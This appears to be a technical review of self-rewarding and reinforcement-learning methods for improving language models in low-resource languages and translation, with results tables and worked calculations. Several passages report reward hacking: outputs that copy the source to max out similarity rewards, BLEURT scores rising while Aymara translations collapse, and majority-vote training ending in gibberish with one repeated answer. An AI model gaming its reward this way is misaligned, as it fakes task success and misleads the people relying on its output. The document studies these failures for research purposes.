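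The test showed that CometKiwi alone could hardly rank Tibetan translations, but it didn't predict how much each language would gain from training. Arabic had the best combined result of all 13 languages but gained almost nothing with the smaller model. For the larger model, the published figures give a Spearman correlation of about −0.16 between the test result and the gain across the 13 languages.

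The test was also much easier than the task in training. Its translations ranged from a human one to nonsense, while GRPO compares 12 attempts by the same model. If quality varied a quarter as much, a correlation of 0.93 would fall to about 0.53, by the earlier formula for a narrow range of quality.

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues' figures don't support either part of their conclusion that gains tend to be largest where the model starts out weakest and where the reward ranks translations best. For the larger model, languages with higher starting chrF++ scores tended to gain more, with a correlation of 0.28 across all languages and 0.67 without Traditional Chinese. Starting scores are also hard to compare between scripts, because chrF++ counts matching characters and a Chinese sentence has few characters.

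Developers who have human translations may not need a QE reward. Supervised training on translations of the same 1,000 sentences improved the smaller model by an average of 2.1 points over three passes, compared with 1.7 for GRPO. GRPO did better in Basque and slightly better in Tibetan, and its updates needed no target-language text.

### Arabic, Yoruba and Tibetan

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues attribute the weak Arabic gains to a strong starting model and to CometKiwi's difficulty with Arabic word formation, which changes the vowels and consonants around a root. Neither explanation fits the other results well. Turkish and Swahili gained more despite starting with higher chrF++ scores, and CometKiwi ranked the graded Arabic translations well, although that ranking test may have been too easy to reveal the difficulty.

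In Yoruba, the larger model gained only 0.12 chrF++ points and its COMET-22 score fell by 0.006, which the researchers take as a sign of reward hacking. This evidence is weak because the fall is tiny and COMET-22 may be unreliable in Yoruba. A run with Spanish source sentences is more concerning. The smaller model's Yoruba chrF++ ended that run 3.43 points below where it started, although an earlier saved version scored slightly above the starting point.

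Training failed much more severely for Tibetan. In a longer run with 10,000 English news sentences and 10,000 updates, the two models started at about 23 and 26 chrF++. Their best saved versions improved on those scores, but the final versions scored below 2, meaning their outputs had almost nothing in common with the reference Tibetan translations.

The researchers attribute this to reward variance collapse. As training went on, all 12 translations of a sentence got nearly the same reward. GRPO's division by the standard deviation then turned tiny differences into full-sized updates, as in the first section's example. The researchers had added 0.0001 to the standard deviation to prevent this, but such a small constant has little effect unless the rewards are almost identical. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, advantages are still 91% of the size they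 would be without it. In Tibetan, the remaining differences were probably mostly noise, because half of the reward came from CometKiwi, whose scores were near-random. When LaBSE gave all 12 translations similar scores, CometKiwi's scores would have determined which ones GRPO reinforced.

This differs from reward hacking, and a better language check would not have helped if all 12 Tibetan translations were in Tibetan. A developer could skip groups with very similar rewards, leave out the division or stop earlier. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues recommend testing saved versions of the model on held-out sentences and keeping the best one. They ran such a test on 100 sentences every 50 updates. A test that uses chrF++ needs human translations of those sentences, but far fewer than supervised training needs.

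### Did readers notice the gains?

In a small blind study, bilingual speakers compared translations from the smaller NLLB model before and after training. Each language had 50 sentence pairs, with one annotator per pair.

| Target language | Gain in chrF++ | Preferred after training | Preferred before training | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese | +3.94 | 68% | 8% | 24% |
| Bengali | +1.98 | 20% | 31% | 49% |
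| Turkish | +0.91 | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| Polish | +0.41 | 35% | 41% | 24% |

Only the Traditional Chinese preference was clear. It is also a special case, because NLLB-200 often confuses Traditional with Simplified characters, and readers would easily notice if training had corrected this. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues suggest that gains of less than two chrF++ points are usually too small for people to notice. In Bengali, however, a gain of almost two points came with a slight preference for the old translations. Only about 23 pairs weren't ties, so that preference could easily be chance, but a sample this small could also miss a real decline. The study did not include Basque, Swahili, Tibetan or Yoruba, so only automatic scores support the gains in those languages.

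### Why LLaMAX switched languages and NLLB did not

LaBSE can't explain why NLLB kept to the right language, even though the reward is the obvious difference. LaBSE ignores language by design, and an untranslated copy of the source gets the highest possible similarity score. The combined reward may have discouraged changes of meaning, as its designers intended, without preventing output in the wrong language.

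NLLB was probably less able to learn to translate into the wrong language. It is a dedicated translation model that starts every output with a code for the target language, whereas LLaMAX is a general language model that takes the target language from a written instruction. LLaMAX also produced the wrong language in 7.67% of cases before training, so GRPO had many examples to reinforce. If NLLB almost never produced a wrong-language translation among its 12 attempts, rewarding one would have had little effect on its training.

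That protection isn't complete. He and colleagues found that NLLB-200-1.3B did switch languages after they retrained a single model on four translation directions. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues instead froze the original weights and trained a small set of added weights, called an adapter, for each language. This probably limited how far the model could drift and kept problems in one language from spreading to another. They found that changing or removing the KL penalty made little difference in Basque and Traditional Chinese. But Tibetan translation collapsed in a longer run with the same kind of adapter, so freezing the weights was not enough there.

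The amount of training differed too. In the shorter runs, each NLLB adapter was trained on about 36,000 sampled translations, and the researchers reported results for the best saved version. A single pass through the WALAR data produces about 2 million translations for one model, spread over 1,016 translation directions. If the model learns an exploit in one direction, such as copying the source, it can use the same exploit in nearly all the others.

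No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. Training LLaMAX on the LaBSE and CometKiwi reward and counting the wrong-language outputs would help separate the effect of the reward from that of the model. Until someone does this, the results in 13 languages are not good evidence that a general language model can do without a language check.

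## Can a model improve in a low-resource language by rewarding itself?

Models have improved by learning from their own answers, but the gains in Swahili are tiny compared with those in English or Thai. Most of these gains were measured using other language models. The multilingual methods mostly take preferences from English rather than asking a model to judge text in its weak languages. The best evidence of improvement comes from translation, where a reward that only compares English sentences raised scores against human references in five low-resource languages.

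### The original loop and what it needs

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the basic loop in English. The model writes several answers to each prompt, then scores them itself using a judging prompt. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair, DPO trains the model on the pairs, and the updated model writes and scores the answers for the next round. Yuan and colleagues found that the model got better at judging as well as at answering, so later rounds could train on better labels.

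A model can improve by rewarding itself if it picks the correct answer in more than half of the pairs that contain one correct and one incorrect answer, even if it judges the language less accurately than it writes it. Suppose a model writes *kabla* (before) correctly in six Swahili answers out of ten and wrongly writes *baada* (after) in the other four. If it picks the correct answer in 80% of such pairs, training makes *kabla* more likely. If it picks the correct answer in only 40%, training makes *baada* more likely, although the model started out writing the right word most of the time. A judge that is right 60% of the time could help even a model that already writes the word correctly in nine answers out of ten.

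So the judge has to do better than chance at spotting the model's own mistakes. This is hardest in a language the model knows poorly, because the gap in knowledge that causes a mistake also makes the mistake hard to notice.

### Preferring translated English answers

*Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-Improving* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) removes the judge. For each Russian prompt, the model writes one answer in Russian. It also answers the English version of the prompt and translates that answer into Russian. The translated answer always counts as the better one. For English prompts, the model's original English answer counts as better than an English translation of its answer in another language. DPO trains the model on both kinds of pair, with an added term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer.

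For a non-English prompt, the label is right whenever

quality of the English answer − loss in translation > quality of the native-language answer

Before training Llama-3-8B-Instruct this way, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 100 pairs in each language. GPT-4 agreed with the label in 74% of Russian pairs and 70% of German ones, but only 57% of Spanish ones, since Llama already wrote Spanish fairly well. They then ran two rounds of training on 1,000 prompts per language. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's on 805 test prompts. The last three columns correct for the judge's preference for longer answers and come from a later paper by the same team, *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

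| Language | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Start, length-controlled | Round 1, length-controlled | Round 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 24.9% | 30.1% | 34.1% | 23.5% | 26.1% | 27.1% |
| Spanish | 18.1% | 21.8% | 21.2% | 17.5% | 18.8% | 15.9% |
| French | 14.2% | 17.5% | 20.3% | 13.6% | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| German | 8.7% | 16.9% | 16.0% | 7.7% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Russian | 7.8% | 18.0% | 19.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% | 13.5% |

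Russian and German gained most in the first round, probably because the model learned to answer in the right language. Llama often replied to Russian prompts in another language, and GPT-4 gave its Russian answers an average of 2.2 out of 10, compared with 7.8 for translated ones. Answers in the wrong language also seem to score very poorly on the benchmark, since the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 won only about 9% of comparisons in Russian and German, against 33% in Spanish. With the same method, the average win rate in the four non-English languages rose by 7.0 points over two rounds for Llama, but by 4.7 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which seldom uses the wrong language.

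Yang and colleagues achieved most of Llama's gain in those four languages with a simpler method. They trained the model to imitate its translated English answers, without preference pairs, and the average rose by 5.2 points. The pairs mattered more for English, where the win rate fell by 3 points with imitation alone and rose by 9 with the full method.

The second round looks much worse once length is taken into account. Length-controlled win rates fell in Spanish, German and Russian, and Spanish finished below its starting point. The labels also became less accurate. As the model's German and Russian improved, translated answers lost much of their advantage, but the rule always labels the translated answer as better, however good the native one is. GPT-4's agreement with the labels in those two languages fell below 60%, which the paper calls low. When the team later reran the method on another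 version of Llama 3 with 3,000 prompts per language, most languages got worse in the second round.

### Bengali, Swahili and Thai

Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with three languages in which Llama 3 is weak, this time with GPT-4o as the judge. They also tried replacing the model's own translations with Google Translate's.

| Language | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 2 with Google Translate |
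|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35.1% | 38.2% | 39.3% | 38.4% |
| Thai | 2.8% | 23.3% | 28.1% | 29.1% |
| Bengali | 1.1% | 4.1% | 4.5% | 6.0% |
| Swahili | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.1% | 3.5% |

The jump in Thai is so large that Llama had probably been answering Thai prompts in another language. In Swahili, its wins rose from about 8 in 805 comparisons to 17. With Google Translate, they rose to about 28, which suggests that the model's own Swahili translations had limited its improvement.

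A poor translation can do harm even when the label correctly ranks it above a worse native answer, because training then teaches the model to write like the poor translation. The label can also be wrong. Suppose the English answer says to take a tablet at seven in the morning. Swahili speakers count the hours from dawn, so the correct phrase is *saa moja*, literally "hour one". A word-for-word translation gives *saa saba*, which means one o'clock. The method would mark the model's native answer as worse than this translation even if the native answer had said *saa moja*.

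An English answer can be translated perfectly and still be wrong for the place where the user lives. A farmer in southern Tanzania who asks in Swahili when to plant maize needs an answer based on the rains that begin around November or December. An answer to the same question in English might recommend April, and the method would then teach the model to recommend April in Swahili. Yang and colleagues didn't test for this problem, and their experiments were unlikely to reveal it because the training and test prompts were originally in English.

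### Finding a reward inside an English-trained model

The follow-up method scores each answer separately, so a native answer can win. It relies on a property of DPO. Training on English preferences raises the probability of some answers more than others, and the size of that change can serve as a score. For an answer in any language, the reward is

reward = β × log( π(answer | English prompt) / π₀(answer | English prompt) ) − α × length

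where π is the model after DPO on English preferences, π₀ is the model before it, and α is set for each language so that preferred and rejected answers have about the same average length. The prompt is in English even if the answer is in Swahili, with a line added to request an answer in Swahili.

If DPO raises the log-probability of one Swahili answer from −120 to −110 and that of another, equally long answer from −100 to −98, their rewards before the length penalty are 1.0 and 0.2 with β at 0.1. The first answer gets the higher reward even though it is less likely under the model both before and after DPO. Comparing the two models removes much of the effect of word frequency and leaves the effect of the English preference training. The remaining signal may be mostly noise for a language that neither model handles well.

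Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the labels on 100 pairs per language. It agreed with 65% of the labels on average across Spanish, Russian, German and French. Agreement was 56% when the prompt was in the same language as the answer, and 47% when the model translated the answer into English before scoring it. A separate reward model trained on human votes between chatbot answers reached 62%, but the sample is too small to distinguish that from 65%. The paper doesn't report agreement for Bengali, Swahili or Thai, where the labels are most in doubt.

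For training, the model wrote ten answers to each prompt, and the best and worst formed a preference pair. The table shows two rounds of the lower-resource experiment. This experiment started from a different Llama 3 model than the previous experiment and used GPT-4 as the judge.

| Language | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Start, length-controlled | Round 1, length-controlled | Round 2, length-controlled |
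|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 17.4% | 24.5% | 32.1% | 17.2% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
| Thai | 14.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% | 10.3% | 21.5% | 23.2% |
| Bengali | 4.4% | 10.2% | 14.1% | 3.0% | 5.9% | 7.9% |
| Swahili | 3.4% | 5.0% | 6.3% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 3.2% |

In Bengali, both the raw and the length-controlled win rates improved clearly. In Swahili, the raw win rate nearly doubled, but the length-controlled rate rose by only 0.6 points, or about five wins in 805. The length problem is clearest in English, where the raw win rate rose by almost 8 points in the second round while the length-controlled rate lost nearly all of its first-round gain. The length penalty reduced the tendency toward longer answers but did not stop it. In the experiment with European languages, average answer length still grew by a third over two rounds.

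### CroCo: the model writes and another model ranks

*CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) uses the model's own answers but scores them with an external reward model, so the method is only partly self-rewarding. The reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, was trained on English preference data but started from a multilingual base model. Hong and colleagues had found that such reward models can transfer to other languages.

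The language model writes 64 answers to each prompt. The answer with the highest reward becomes the preferred answer. The rejected answer is the one whose reward is closest to two standard deviations below the average, because earlier work in English had found this more useful than the lowest-reward answer. DPO then trains the model once on these pairs.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the reward model only needs to rank answers correctly within each language, because shifting all of a language's rewards by the same amount doesn't affect DPO. That holds when both answers in a pair are in the same language, but in their joint training on seven languages, a pair could contain answers in two different languages. The shift did little damage there because average rewards differed by at most about 0.9 points between languages, compared with a spread of about 6 points within each language. All seven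 are widely used European languages, so a developer who added Maasai would have to check the size of the shift again.

The study covers 14 languages. Seven are used in the main training, and three more (Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish) are used to test whether the gains carry over. The other four (Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh) each have a separately trained model. According to the abstract, the trained models beat their originals in 28 of 30 judged comparisons. The results for individual languages don't quite match that count. Across the seven main languages, two models and two judges, the trained models won 26 of 28 comparisons, including one at 50.4%. EuroLLM-9B was the only model tested in the four lower-resource languages. Its trained versions beat the original in all four, by the most in Galician and Welsh.

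Tests with known answers show much smaller effects. The 32 tests covered reading, knowledge and reasoning in the seven main languages, and none was in a low-resource language. Joint training changed EuroLLM's scores by between −1.3 and +1.2 points, with an average of +0.4. For the smaller aya-3B, the average change was less than 0.1. These scores don't confirm the gains the judges found, but they don't contradict the judges' results, because a model can write better answers without knowing more.

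It is also unclear how much the non-English labels contributed. EuroLLM improved by an average of 0.4 points across six languages when its preference pairs were all in English, and by 0.9 when they were in the test language. That advantage came entirely from Italian, and English pairs did slightly better on average in the other five languages.

Zhang and colleagues also tried scoring fresh answers throughout training instead of labelling one fixed set in advance. On Danish tests, this online version stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score, while ordinary DPO gained about 0.6 points. They suspect that online training amplified the reward model's biases, which would fit the overoptimisation seen with translation metrics. But they tested the online version in only one language and with 16 answers per prompt instead of 64, so the smaller sample may partly explain the result.

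### A translation model that grades itself

Translation offers a closer match to the original loop. In *SSR-Zero* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-7B translated 13,130 English and Chinese sentences, then scored its own translations from 0 to 100 without a reference. GRPO trained the model on those scores, plus a fixed reward for following the output format. The judging prompt tells the model to give zero to a translation that is in the wrong language, adds irrelevant content or offers several versions. This penalises two of the faults that ruined the MetricX-only model, if Qwen can recognise them.

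The method improved Qwen's translations by 18.1% from Chinese into English and 14.7% from English into Chinese, as measured by xCOMET and CometKiwi. Adding COMET scores, which use human references, produced an even stronger model. Yang and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently strong language model can already evaluate translations well enough to learn from its own scores.

Qwen is most likely to meet that condition in English and Chinese. The paper also reports that the method generalises well to low-resource language pairs, with experiments on Gujarati and Kazakh. Swahili would probably be a harder test, because even the newer Qwen3-8B could barely write it before WALAR training. A model that weak in a language produces few good translations to reward and may not recognise the good ones. It would also have to detect output in the wrong language by itself.

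### Translating into a language and back

Round-trip translation provides a reward without judging the low-resource text. In *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, Attia and Fikri (2026) had NLLB translate English sentences into a low-resource language and back. The reward was the chrF++ score between the original sentence and the back-translation. They trained the model with GRPO on 6,000 English sentences and needed no existing text in the other language.

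They tested the result properly, by comparing translations out of English with human references. The table shows chrF++ before and after training.

| Target language | 600M model, before | 600M model, after | 1.3B model, before | 1.3B model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyula | 18.03 | 22.50 | 18.24 | 22.97 |
| Wolof | 20.73 | 23.96 | 24.73 | 26.66 |
| Central Aymara | 24.38 | 28.13 | 26.01 | 28.73 |
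| Bhojpuri | 43.07 | 43.97 | 44.31 | 44.77 |
| Friulian | 45.75 | 47.61 | 49.41 | 50.76 |
| Russian | 48.80 | 52.79 | 50.10 | 55.16 |

Translation improved for every language at both model sizes, by an average of 3.0 points for the smaller model and 2.7 for the larger one. Some of this gain may come from the models adapting to the type of text, because the training and test sentences came from the same collection. Translations into Dyula, Wolof and Aymara remained far from the reference translations.

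Part of the improvement came from translating sentences that the original model left out. In one Russian example, the original model translated only the question about a horse's name and dropped "Sounds great to me, I'm so excited!" Round-trip translation penalises omissions because the back-translation can't recover the missing words. The trained model included the first sentence but still asked about horses in the plural, an error that back-translation can easily hide.

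Dyula gained more than 4 points and Bhojpuri less than 1. The Bhojpuri translations also got slightly worse on two other measures. A language model trained on Bhojpuri assigned them lower probability, and their back-translations into English were less similar to the originals. Attia and Fikri suggest that Bhojpuri's varied word forms are responsible, but Russian also has many word forms and was among the languages that gained most.

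Back-translation, an older method, did about as well as the round-trip reward. The model translates text from the target language into English, then trains on translating that English back into the original text. Back-translation averaged 36.2 chrF++ with the smaller model and 38.4 with the larger one, compared with 36.5 and 38.2 for the round-trip reward. In Bhojpuri, it scored 1.4 points higher than the round-trip reward with the smaller model and 2.5 points higher with the larger one. A developer who has even a few thousand sentences in the target language should therefore try back-translation first.

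### Why a round trip can reward copying

The reward measures whether the English sentence can be recovered, not whether the translation is correct. For example, a correct Swahili translation of "Boil the water before you drink it" might be translated back into English as "Boil water before drinking it", which means the same but gets a chrF++ of only about 51. A model that copies the English sentence in both directions instead of translating it gets 100.

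A consistent mistake can also go undetected. If the model writes *baada* ("after") for "before" and also reads *baada* as "before", the sentence comes back intact, but a Swahili speaker would read it as advice to drink the water first. In the extreme case, the two directions of translation could converge on a code that only the model understands.

Copying evidently didn't become widespread in these experiments, since it would have lowered the chrF++ scores against human references. NLLB's target-language code probably helped prevent it. Attia and Fikri also say the model was trained on the back-translation step, so the better forward translations may be a side effect of the two directions sharing weights. In that case, training gave little direct reward for copying in the forward step. A general language model trained on both steps would need a language check like the one in WALAR.

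Training did break down when Attia and Fikri replaced chrF++ with BLEURT, a learned metric, as the smaller model's reward in an Aymara experiment. BLEURT scores rose while the quality of the Aymara translations collapsed. BLEURT only had to compare two English sentences, so a shortage of Aymara data didn't cause its errors. A learned metric can therefore be unsafe to optimise against even when a round trip means it never has to evaluate text in the low-resource language.

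### When the grader shares the reward's errors

As with translation metrics, a model can appear to improve when its reward and its grader both score the same feature too highly. This could have happened in several ways in the chat experiments.

Length bias is the clearest example, because the length-controlled results measure it. A preference for translated text is another. Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding trains a model to write text that resembles a translation from English. GPT-4o, which graded the results in Bengali, Swahili and Thai, is known to favour machine-translated text more often in low-resource languages. Yang and colleagues argue that the risk is small because language models translate fluently and because a different system had translated the test prompts. Neither point rules out the possibility that GPT-4o favoured answers because they read like translations.

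The implicit reward is more directly linked to its grader, because GPT-4 labelled the English preferences behind it, which come from the UltraFeedback dataset, and then judged the trained model. Part of the measured gain may therefore come from the model learning what GPT-4 rates highly.

CroCo used two judges, which allows a rough estimate of the problem. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B belongs to the same model family as the base of the reward model, while Magistral comes from a different company. Averaged over seven languages, the trained aya-3B beat the original model 61.0% of the time with Qwen as judge, but only 51.8% with Magistral. For EuroLLM, the figures were 56.2% and 54.2%.

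Magistral is a weaker judge, which would also shrink the margin. If a judge is right with probability q and its mistakes are random, then

observed win rate = 50% + (2q − 1) × (true win rate − 50%)

On M-RewardBench, Qwen chose the better answer 90.8% of the time and Magistral 78.9%. If both judges were as accurate here, Magistral's figure for EuroLLM would have been about 54.4%, which almost exactly matches its actual figure. Its figure for aya-3B would have been 57.8%, six points higher than it was. That gap could exist because the Qwen judge and the Qwen-based reward model share preferences, or because Magistral is worse at judging aya's answers than its benchmark accuracy would imply.

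The table shows how many of each method's languages fall in classes 0 to 2 of the six-class scale, and which checks used human references or known answers. Bengali, Thai, Galician and Kazakh are in class 3, so they don't count here. For the first two methods, the totals count the languages used in training.

| Method | Languages in classes 0 to 2 | Main grader | Human references or known answers |
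|---|---|---|---|
| Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding | 1 of 8 (Swahili) | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Mathematics problems; multiple-choice tests |
| Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding | 1 of 8 (Swahili) | GPT-4 | Multiple-choice tests in five European languages |
| CroCo | 3 of 14 (Irish, Maltese, Welsh) | Qwen3.6 and Magistral | Reading, knowledge and reasoning tests in ten European languages |
| SSR-Zero | 1 of 4 (Gujarati) | xCOMET and CometKiwi | Human references in English–Chinese, through xCOMET |
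| Round-trip reward | 5 of 6 (all but Russian) | chrF++ | Human references in all six |

The mathematics result is the strongest of the known-answer checks for chat models. After two rounds of Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding, Llama's accuracy on human-translated word problems rose by an average of 11.6 points in the five training languages. After one round, it rose by 16.2 points in five languages not used in training, including Swahili and Bengali. But Yang and colleagues kept only the training problems that the model had solved correctly in English, so this version of the reward depended on an answer key, which doesn't exist for most of what a chatbot writes.

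Scores on the multiple-choice tests barely changed. Llama's average on a multilingual knowledge test went from 56.7% to 56.9% under Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding, and from 53.5% to 53.6% with the implicit reward. Both papers count this as a success, because preference training can make a model forget what it knows. The small changes also mean that the higher win rates came from how the models answered, including the length and language of their answers. GPT-4 and GPT-4o judged those answers, so the win rates don't show whether Swahili speakers would prefer them.

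## Do errors build up when a model keeps learning from its own labels?

Errors can build up when a model keeps learning from its own labels. In English experiments, such models often improved at first and then got worse, and one weak model lost nine points of accuracy in two rounds. A limited search found no study that followed a self-rewarding model over many rounds in a low-resource language. The closest measurements come from models that switched from Ukrainian or Thai to English while training on correct answers, and from a Norwegian model that stayed fluent.

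### How one round's error affects the next

If a judge overrates Swahili that sounds translated from English, more of that Swahili ends up among the preferred answers, and DPO or GRPO then trains the model to write more of it. The next round's answers differ more from the ones the judge was tested on, so the judge's measured accuracy becomes a poorer guide to how well it labels them.

A fixed outside judge scores answers the same way in every round, but in a self-rewarding loop the scoring changes as the model trains. For example, the implicit reward described earlier measures how much training has raised an answer's log-probability, and DPO raises this quantity for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. If the first round wrongly prefers the Swahili sentence that says to boil water after drinking it, that sentence starts the second round with a higher reward relative to the rejected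 one, and similar sentences may too, so the model is more likely to make the same labeling mistake again.

Retraining a separate reward model between rounds doesn't necessarily break the feedback loop, because the new reward model learns from answers generated by the model in training. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) analyses this case mathematically and concludes that ordinary training can collapse because it doesn't account for the model's influence on later reward models.

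Learning from its own labels can harm a model in several ways. Training stagnates if the labels stop separating better answers from worse ones. It drifts if a feature that the judge overrates becomes slightly more common each round, possibly while quality is still rising. It collapses if the model finds an output that gets a high reward whatever the prompt. Drift is the hardest to notice because a test that doesn't measure the feature won't detect it.

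### A toy calculation

The numbers in this calculation are an illustration, not a measurement. In each round, a model writes four answers to every prompt, a judge picks the highest-scoring one, and the model learns to write answers like those picked. The best of four scores is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. If the score has a correlation of r with quality, then

gain in quality per round = 1.03 × r

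standard deviations. That is 0.51 at r = 0.5 and 0.10 at r = 0.1. The same formula applies to any other feature of the text. If English-like phrasing has a correlation of 0.5 with the score, it rises by 0.51 every round, even if it has nothing to do with quality. The table shows the total change, in standard deviations, for four assumptions about the correlation.

| Round | Stays at 0.5 | Stays at 0.1 | Starts at 0.5 and halves each round | Starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.2 each round |
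|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 1.03 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 1.54 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 2.57 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

If a judge's score has a correlation of 0.1 with quality and 0.5 with English-like phrasing, then after five rounds quality is up by half a standard deviation, but the average answer is more English-like than 99% of the original ones. If the correlation with quality halves each round, quality levels off. If that correlation eventually turns negative, quality rises and then declines, much like the gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured. The correlation could turn negative if a little English-like phrasing is harmless but a lot of it makes the text worse.

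The calculation assumes that everything is normally distributed, that the model fully matches the average of the picked answers, and that its answers regain their original variety before the next round. Real training breaks these assumptions. The scores of the picked answers have only 70% of the original spread, so later rounds have less to choose from unless the model produces new variety. A KL penalty slows the model's change, and phrasing can't become more than fully English. The calculation also can't produce a sudden collapse, which requires an output far outside the original range.

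### Five rounds of self-labelling

In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) ran a self-rewarding loop for longer than most studies do. They first fine-tuned two models of about 7 billion parameters, Llama 3 and Llama 2, on 3,400 human-written examples. In each later round, the model wrote five answers per prompt, ranked them with an implicit reward of this kind, and trained on the best and worst with DPO. The table shows average accuracy on five English tests of science, social reasoning and arithmetic. CREAM is also the name of the remedy the researchers propose.

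| Self-labelled rounds | Llama 3, plain loop | Llama 3, CREAM | Llama 2, plain loop | Llama 2, CREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.24% | 80.24% | 49.35% | 49.35% |
| 1 | 80.99% | 81.72% | 48.00% | 48.83% |
| 2 | 80.71% | 83.37% | 40.08% | 50.51% |
| 3 | 79.32% | 83.65% | – | – |
| 4 | 75.55% | 83.08% | – | – |
| 5 | 68.59% | 82.73% | – | – |

In the plain loop, Llama 3 gained less than a point in the first round and then lost 0.3, 1.4, 3.8 and 7.0 points. Growing losses are what one would expect if errors compound. Llama 2 started much weaker and never improved.

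The labels were very noisy. Wang and colleagues had two Llama 3 models rank the same answers, one from before the first round of self-labelled training and one from after it. The models agreed on both the best and the worst answer for only 3% of prompts, compared with the 5% expected from two random rankings of five answers.

CREAM uses this kind of disagreement to weaken the labels. It compares the current model's ranking with the previous model's, using Kendall's τ, and trains on

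loss = C × (DPO loss) + (1 − C) × (DPO loss with the labels reversed)

where C = (τ + 1)/2, averaged over all prompts. If the two models always agree, C is 1 and this is ordinary DPO. If their rankings are unrelated, C is 0.5 and training pushes the model to treat both answers alike. With this change, Llama 3 peaked in the third round and then lost less than a point. Simply cutting the DPO loss to a quarter of its strength achieved much less, with 81.32% after two rounds.

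CREAM may not help with the errors most likely in a low-resource language. A model that overrates translated-sounding Swahili in every round would be perfectly consistent, so CREAM would give those labels full weight.

### Sudden collapse under majority votes

The decline can be much more abrupt when a model rewards itself for agreeing with its most common answer. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and rewarded those whose final answer matched the majority. Training this way on DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems, roughly doubled the model's accuracy on three held-out tests. At its peak, the model reached about 75% of the final performance achieved by training on the correct answers.

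Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps. At 16 problems per step, that is at most 9,600 problems, so it began to fall before the model had seen the whole dataset once. The reward then jumped while accuracy collapsed. The model was writing almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem, which earns the highest possible reward because identical answers always agree. On an easier dataset, MATH, the collapse came only after more than two passes through the data.

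*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single prompt, a majority-vote reward drives the model towards certainty in whichever answer was already most likely, right or wrong. The experiments in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) suggest that collapse is common but depends on the model. Under prolonged training with majority votes, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised in mathematics, stayed stable. Even that model collapsed after about 200 steps when it was rewarded for its own confidence.

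A collapse doesn't always show up on other tests. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that confidence rewards concentrated the model's probability on very few tokens. Majority-vote rewards led the model to give a consistent but wrong final answer, but its reasoning mostly stayed orderly and its scores on programming and general knowledge hardly changed.

Majority voting needs short answers that can match exactly, so these results apply most directly to exam questions and mathematics. Something similar might happen with a Yoruba chatbot, which could settle on a stock reply that it always scores highly when prompted to judge its own output, but this is conjecture.

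### Why many wrong votes do little harm

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain why training on majority votes works even though many of the votes are wrong. Each GRPO update combines the effects of many prompts, and they found that a prompt's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that prompt. Wrong labels that push the model in unrelated directions therefore mostly cancel out, but their effects add up if they push in the same direction.

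Researchers tested how label errors affect training by corrupting correct labels and measuring the cosine between the resulting update and the one the correct labels would give. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and a negative cosine means training moves away from the goal. Flipping 20% of the labels at random left the cosine at about 1. Flipping the same share by a rule that marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers correct cut it to 0.29. Flipping 31% by the same rule cut it to −0.13. Errors in the model's majority-vote labels behaved like random ones.

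Self-labelling can correct some of a model's mistakes. Before training, Qwen3-4B's most common answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard test problems. After 20 steps of training on its own majority-vote answers to other problems, that answer was right on 13 of the 66, about three times as many as chance variation would produce. Training on correct labels helped more. On a wider set of 500 problems, the model's most common answer was right 74.7% of the time before training, 77.2% after training on its own votes and 84.5% after training on correct labels.

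These results are consistent with the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues observed, because twenty steps of 256 problems is about 5,100 problems, fewer than their model had seen when its accuracy peaked. Wilson and colleagues also found that errors from successive steps added up slightly faster than random errors would.

A model's errors are probably less random in low-resource languages. If a model confuses *kabla* (before) with *baada* (after), the error affects every Swahili prompt about the order of events. A preference for English-like phrasing could affect nearly every prompt. Wilson and colleagues expect self-generated labels to fail where many prompts share the same misconception, but they tested only mathematics.

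### Drift towards English

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) provides the clearest measurements of drift outside English. The researchers translated school mathematics problems into five languages and trained small models with GRPO, rewarding only correct final answers. Llama-3.2-3B's reasoning switched abruptly from Ukrainian to English between steps 100 and 250. Over the whole run, the share of Ukrainian words in its reasoning fell from 82.9% to 0.3%, while its accuracy rose from 53.8% to 70.9%.

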